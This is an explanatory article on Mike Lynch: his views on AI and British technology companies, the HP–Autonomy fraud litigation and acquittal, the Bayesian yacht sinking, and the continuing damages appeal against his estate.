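Lynch's descriptions of his work changed with the times. When he joined Cambridge Enterprise in 2010, its announcement described Autonomy's speciality as "Meaning Based Computing". In 2017 he told Archives of IT that he hoped people would remember Autonomy as "one of the world's first true AI companies", and that his doctorate had been in what would now be called machine learning. His description of the doctorate is fair, but whether Autonomy was an AI company depends on how broadly the term is defined, since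 its core software matched documents by statistics.

Lynch made his fullest remarks on AI in this period in the 2017 interview. He spoke of recent breakthroughs and of machines' ability "to actually understand", and he expected treatments to be designed for individual patients, especially in cancer. He cited a report he had read the day before, which predicted that "three out of ten jobs are going to go", but he did not name it or say when the jobs would be lost. He advised people starting a career in computing to learn principles, because particular technologies would change, and he approved of teaching children coding instead of PowerPoint.

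The interviewer then asked whether he saw no catastrophe ahead. Lynch laughed and said there was "lots of room for catastrophe", with enough scenarios to fill four hours, but he did not go through them. He cited the biologist Edward Wilson's observation that people have Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions and "the technology of the gods". He thought much of the difficulty in the world came from these three moving at different speeds. His examples were politicians' trouble securing the electricity supply and taxing money that moves around the world.

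He was talking there about technology and politics in general. He did not say whether AI might escape human control, propose rules for it, or discuss how it might change cyber attacks. Darktrace's directors warned in 2021 that criminals might get cheap AI tools for attacks, but Lynch had left the board by then, so the warning is not evidence of his opinion.

### How Britain could build technology companies

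Lynch told Archives of IT that when he started out, Britain had no start-up scene and therefore no finance. People assumed that if something were possible, IBM would have done it. Some in Cambridge also felt that commerce was "a little bit dirty" and that marketing was cheating. He gave the cheap home computers of the 1980s, the BBC Micro and the Sinclair machines, much of the credit for changing this, because they showed that technology could be a business. Autonomy and the chip designer ARM then trained many of the people who went on to start their own companies.

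In Cambridge Judge Business School's *In technology, finding and nurturing the right people is key* (2016), Lynch urged MBA students to go to the engineering department and find people who did not speak their language. He wrote that there should be no limit on the pay of people who create value, and that a company should admire a failed "moon shot" because one occasionally succeeds. He also praised scarcity, writing that he had started his first business with £2,000 and that worrying about meeting the payroll had quickly taught him the essentials.

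Lynch was less clear about keeping successful companies in Britain. He complained about British takeover rules but did not call for a change in the law. He also measured the success of ARM and Autonomy partly by the prices foreign buyers had paid for them, including £24 billion for ARM. Invoke's approach addressed young companies' shortage of money and experienced managers, but it did not change who eventually owned them. Darktrace and Featurespace were both sold to American buyers.

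## The fraud cases, the acquittal, Lynch's death and the continuing appeal

On 20 November 2012, six months after Lynch left, HP announced an $8.8 billion write-down of Autonomy. This cut Autonomy's value in HP's accounts by about four-fifths of the purchase price. HP blamed more than $5 billion of the write-down on improper accounting at Autonomy before the sale. It said a senior Autonomy manager had revealed this after Lynch's departure. HP attributed the rest to its own low share price and to smaller expected benefits from combining the two businesses.

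Lynch denied the accusation the same day. He said that HP had mismanaged Autonomy and lost its best people, and that the auditors, Deloitte, had approved the accounts. A week later, in an open letter, he asked HP's board to publish the calculation behind the $5 billion.

The English judge who found that Lynch had committed fraud also concluded that HP's corporate objectives had largely driven the write-down, according to Solicitors Journal's *ACL Netherlands v Sandelson*.

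HP took its allegations to the British and American authorities. Britain's Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation in January 2015 without clearing Lynch. It had too little evidence on some allegations for a realistic prospect of conviction, and it left the others to the Americans. HP then sued Lynch and Sushovan Hussain, Autonomy's former finance chief, in London for about $5 billion. Lynch countersued over HP's public accusations. When HP split in two later that year, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) took over the case.

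In April 2018 a San Francisco jury convicted Hussain of 16 counts of wire and securities fraud, and the judge later sentenced him to five years in prison. In November 2018 prosecutors charged Lynch and Stephen Chamberlain, Autonomy's former vice president of finance.

### What the English judge found

The civil trial began in March 2019 and lasted 93 days, including 20 days in which HP's lawyers cross-examined Lynch. Mr Justice Hildyard announced his findings in January 2022 and published the full judgment in May. *Summary of Conclusions of Mr Justice Hildyard* (Hildyard, 2022) explains that, for its main claim, HP had to prove that Autonomy's published information was false or misleading and that Lynch himself knew it.

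Much of the case concerned revenue recognition, the decision about when a company may count a sale as income. Investors expected Autonomy to meet its forecasts every quarter. Hildyard found that when software sales fell short, the company used other means to cover the gap and hid them from investors.

One was to resell other companies' computers, usually at a loss, although Autonomy described itself as a pure software company. The law firm CMS's account of the case, *Autonomy Securities Litigation*, puts these sales at $202.7 million. A company that buys machines for $11 million and sells them for $10 million loses $1 million, but its revenue goes up by $10 million. Autonomy reported the hardware revenue together with its software sales and booked some of the hardware's cost as marketing, which kept its gross margin (revenue less the cost of the goods sold, as a share of revenue) looking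 healthy. Lynch and Hussain argued that the hardware helped to win software customers. Hildyard called that a pretext, meant mainly for Deloitte and Autonomy's audit committee.

Autonomy also sold licences to resellers, and HP challenged 37 of these sales. An invented example shows how they brought revenue forward. Autonomy has forecast revenue of $220 million for each of the first two quarters, but by 31 March it has sold only $212 million of software. A bank is considering an $8 million licence but won't sign before May. On the evening of 31 March, Autonomy sells the licence to a reseller at that price and counts the revenue at once. In the second quarter the bank signs, and other customers buy another $212 million of software.

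| $ million | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to final customers | 212 | 220 |
| Revenue in the accounts | 220 | 212 |

Autonomy has met its first forecast, but it can't count the bank's $8 million again, so it needs another reseller sale to meet the second. If the bank never signs, Autonomy will have counted the first $8 million without a real customer.

Selling through resellers is normal if the reseller takes on real risk. Hildyard found that these resellers did not investigate what they were buying, played no part in selling it on and often could not have paid from their own money. Both sides understood that the resellers would never have to. Autonomy usually arranged such a sale on the day it noticed a shortfall. Hildyard found that Hussain directed the practice and that Lynch "encouraged and presided over" it.

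If no final customer appeared, Autonomy sometimes bought something it hardly needed from the reseller so that the reseller could pay its debt. Autonomy also bought other companies' products so that they would buy its software. IDOL, its core software, had no list price, so Autonomy could charge a great deal, and the customer had little reason to object because Autonomy supplied the money. Hildyard found that Autonomy should have recorded these swaps at their net value.

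The fourth practice involved customers who paid Autonomy regular fees to store their archives. Autonomy offered them much lower fees in return for a lump sum, which it described as payment for a software licence. A genuine licence sale would have justified counting all the money as revenue immediately. Hildyard found that neither side expected the new rights to be used, so Autonomy was giving up future income to report more now.

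The last practice concerned sales to original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), which build another company's software into their own products and pay a royalty on each one they sell. Investors valued this income because it kept coming in at little extra cost. Autonomy's OEM figures included large one-off sales to customers who were not OEMs and paid no royalties. HP disputed only the classification of these sales as OEM sales. Hildyard found that Lynch and Hussain knew all five practices gave a false picture.

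HP failed on a sixth claim, about four other transactions from late 2010 and early 2011. Hildyard decided that Autonomy's treatment of them might have been a legitimate accounting judgement. HP's lawyers had not questioned Lynch about them, apparently because they ran out of time.

Deloitte's approval of the accounts did not protect Lynch, because Hildyard found that neither the auditors nor the audit committee had been fully informed. It also did not matter whether HP had checked Autonomy too hastily, because a defendant cannot escape a fraud claim by showing that a more careful buyer would have discovered the truth.

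Hildyard also had doubts about HP's evidence. Some of its witnesses seemed to have rehearsed their accounts through several American proceedings, and some had given evidence under promises of immunity. He relied most on the documents in the trial bundle, which held more than 28,000. His findings are therefore stronger than if they had rested on those witnesses, although he still had to infer what Lynch knew.

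### The extradition and the American trial

The home secretary, Priti Patel, approved Lynch's extradition on 28 January 2022, the day Hildyard announced his findings. The High Court rejected Lynch's challenge in April 2023, and he arrived in San Francisco the next month. He spent more than a year there under guard, on $100 million bail.

The trial of Lynch and Chamberlain opened in March 2024 before Judge Charles Breyer, who had also presided over Hussain's trial. The main charge was wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to carry out a scheme to obtain money by deception. Prosecutors had to prove that each man intended to defraud. They also charged both men with conspiracy, and Lynch with securities fraud, a charge Breyer dismissed during the trial.

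Prosecutors called more than 30 witnesses, including Léo Apotheker, who ran HP when it agreed to buy Autonomy. The prosecutors described much the same practices as HP had described in London, along with backdated contracts, and portrayed Lynch as a controlling boss who drove the scheme. They accused Chamberlain of helping to falsify the books.

The defence said that Autonomy's accounts followed British rules, that Deloitte had reviewed them, and that HP had rushed into the purchase and then botched it. Lynch testified that he had concentrated on technology and strategy, left accounting to Hussain and the finance staff, and played no part in many of the disputed transactions. On 6 June 2024, after about two days of deliberation, the jury acquitted both men of all the remaining charges.

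The acquittal and the English judgment are consistent. Hildyard needed to find only that fraud was more likely than not, whereas the American jurors could convict only if they all agreed that guilt was proved beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who thought it 75% likely that Lynch knew about the false accounts should find against him in the English case and acquit him in the American one.

The two courts also answered different questions on different evidence. Hildyard had to decide whether Lynch knew that Autonomy's published information was misleading, while the jury had to decide whether he had joined a criminal scheme to defraud. Hildyard had 20 days of Lynch's cross-examination and a very large number of documents, and he gave reasons for his decision. The jury heard a shorter case with different witnesses and gave no reasons, as is usual for juries, so we can't know from its verdict whether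 it thought the accounts were honest.

A jury had already found beyond reasonable doubt that Hussain, Autonomy's finance chief, had committed fraud. Lynch's jury could have believed that too and still doubted that Lynch was part of it, which was roughly the view he encouraged in his own testimony.

### The sinking of the Bayesian

Lynch died on 19 August 2024, along with his daughter Hannah and five other people, when the family's yacht Bayesian sank off Porticello in Sicily. Fifteen people survived. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) concluded in its *Report on the investigation of the foundering of the sailing yacht Bayesian*, published in November 2026, that a violent downburst from a thunderstorm knocked the yacht onto its side at anchor, and it flooded and sank. The chief inspector, Rob Loder, said in MAIB's *Bayesian report and safety flyer published* (2026) that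 winds of at least 68 knots (126 km/h) had pushed it over in less than 15 seconds. The crew did not know of the danger because nobody had ever assessed the yacht's stability at anchor with its sails down. Lo Preiato (2026) reported in *Bayesian, escluso l'errore di progettazione* that experts working for the Italian prosecutors favoured a different explanation, and were ruling out a design fault and concentrating on the yacht's movable keel and the crew's decisions. Three people are under investigation in Italy, according to Diretta Sicilia's *Bayesian, il naufragio causato da errori dell'equipaggio* (2026).

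### What HP had lost

HPE continued its claim against Lynch's estate. Hildyard had heard the evidence on damages in February 2024 and gave his decision on 22 July 2025.

HP had paid £25.50 a share. Hildyard had to work out what HP would have paid if Autonomy had always published accurate information. Simmons & Simmons' *Quantum awarded in HP’s claim against former CEO and CFO of Autonomy* (2025) explains that he was not to reduce the price for the shock of discovering a fraud, because in that scenario there was no fraud to discover.

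The two sides' experts started from HP's own valuation model and ended up $3 billion apart. The model estimated Autonomy's future cash and converted it into a present value. For the years after a detailed forecast ends, such models commonly use this formula:

value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate)

HP's expert argued that honest accounts would have shown a weaker software business. He cut long-term growth from 4% to 3.5% and also reduced the expected benefits of combining the companies. With a discount rate of 10%, chosen here only for illustration, the lower growth rate reduces the part of the value that depends on long-term growth by about 8%. The defendants' expert kept growth at 4%. He pointed out that without the disputed transactions Autonomy would have looked smaller but had higher margins. Reselling hardware at a loss had raised revenue while reducing profit.

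Hildyard settled on £23.00 a share. He thought HP badly wanted to transform itself, had fixed on Autonomy as the best target and would still have valued IDOL highly. He also considered Lynch an "exceptionally persuasive negotiator" who would have limited any discount. In *Autonomy dispute High Court hands down first quantum judgment*, McGowan, Lanceley and colleagues describe his method as "broad-brush", since nobody can know exactly how an imaginary negotiation would have ended.

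By this calculation, the fraud had raised the price by about 11%, and HP lost £2.50 on each of about 279 million shares, or £697.9 million in total. At the exchange rate both sides had agreed, that is about $1.08 billion, roughly an eighth of the write-down.

HP had also argued that if it had known the truth, it would not have bought Lynch's and Hussain's shares at all, which could have increased its damages. But it accepted that it would still have bought everyone else's at a lower price. Hildyard refused to accept both claims, which contradicted each other, and applied the £2.50 to every share.

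### Why the reported totals differ

News reports give several figures for the damages, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £646.2 million | The 92.6% of shares that Lynch and Hussain did not own |
| £697.9 million | All the shares |
| About £740 million | All the shares, plus $55.7 million that Autonomy companies lost directly on some of the deals |
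| $1.004 billion | The £646.2 million converted into dollars |
| $1.24 billion, or about £920 million | The total in March 2026, including interest |

Colliander (2026) wrote in *Slaget om 920 miljoner pund* that interest and legal costs raised the sum from about £698 million to £920 million. Interest was certainly the largest part of the increase, and the Law Society Gazette's *Biggest civil fraud trial concludes with £177m award* (2026) puts it at $236 million. Legal costs probably explain little, since a specialist costs judge still had to assess them.

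Exchange rates account for much of the rest. Hildyard treated the main loss as a dollar loss and converted £646.2 million at $1.554 to the pound, which gives $1.004 billion. By March 2026 a pound bought about $1.34, so the estate needed about £750 million to pay the same number of dollars. HPE had to give credit for money it had already received, which reduced the total. Deloitte had settled for $45 million and Hussain for about $104 million (£77 million), although HPE could first deduct some costs and set part of the money against other claims.

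The estate objected to bearing the loss from the fall in the pound, and its argument depended on the odd structure of the case. British law made Autonomy liable to the buyer of its shares because it had published the false information. HP owned Autonomy by then, so suing it would only have moved money within the group. Autonomy therefore admitted liability to HP's purchasing company in September 2014 and sued Lynch and Hussain to recover the money.

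The estate said that Autonomy should bear any currency losses after that admission. Stewarts' *Key findings in the Autonomy consequentials judgment* reports that Hildyard disagreed because Lynch's obligation lasted until the court had decided the claim. At the September 2014 exchange rate of roughly $1.63, the estate would have needed about £616 million to pay the main award, so the dispute over currency losses is worth more than £130 million.

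HPE had asked for $1.79 billion. In his ruling of 24 March 2026, Hildyard allowed only simple interest, not compound, and stopped it at 1 May 2023. Solicitors Journal reports that he did this because HP had grossly exaggerated its claim from the start, which had made the case much longer. He refused the estate permission to appeal on all four of its grounds.

### The estate's appeal

The estate then applied directly to the Court of Appeal, this time on fourteen grounds. In late August 2026 Lady Justice Asplin allowed four to proceed and rejected the other ten as having no real prospect of success. According to Colliander, the four concern whether Lynch knew about the false accounting, how Hildyard calculated the damages and which exchange rates he used.

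Both sides claimed to be pleased. HPE said the decision confirmed that HP had been the victim of a fraud, since the court had rejected almost every substantive point in the appeal. A spokesperson for Lynch's family said HP had greatly exaggerated its claim and had caused most of its losses itself. Hildyard's ruling on interest supports the family's point about exaggeration. HPE is right that most of the appeal failed at this stage, but Lynch's knowledge is an important point because he was liable under the main claim only for false statements he knew about.

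Colliander wrote that the appeal could reduce the damages but was unlikely to clear Lynch. The damages are sensitive to the hypothetical share price used to calculate them. If the Court of Appeal raised that price from £23.00 to £23.50, the loss on the shares would fall by a fifth.

The estate is worth about £500 million, so winning the currency argument alone would still leave it unable to pay. HPE's lawyers have said they might pursue Lynch's widow, Angela Bacares, and examine his past transactions with family members. HPE had tried to remove Jeremy Sandelson, who administers the estate. Young (2026) reported in July, in *HP drops bid to remove manager of Mike Lynch's £500m estate*, that HPE had agreed to let him stay if the family won permission to appeal. The case will probably continue into 2027.
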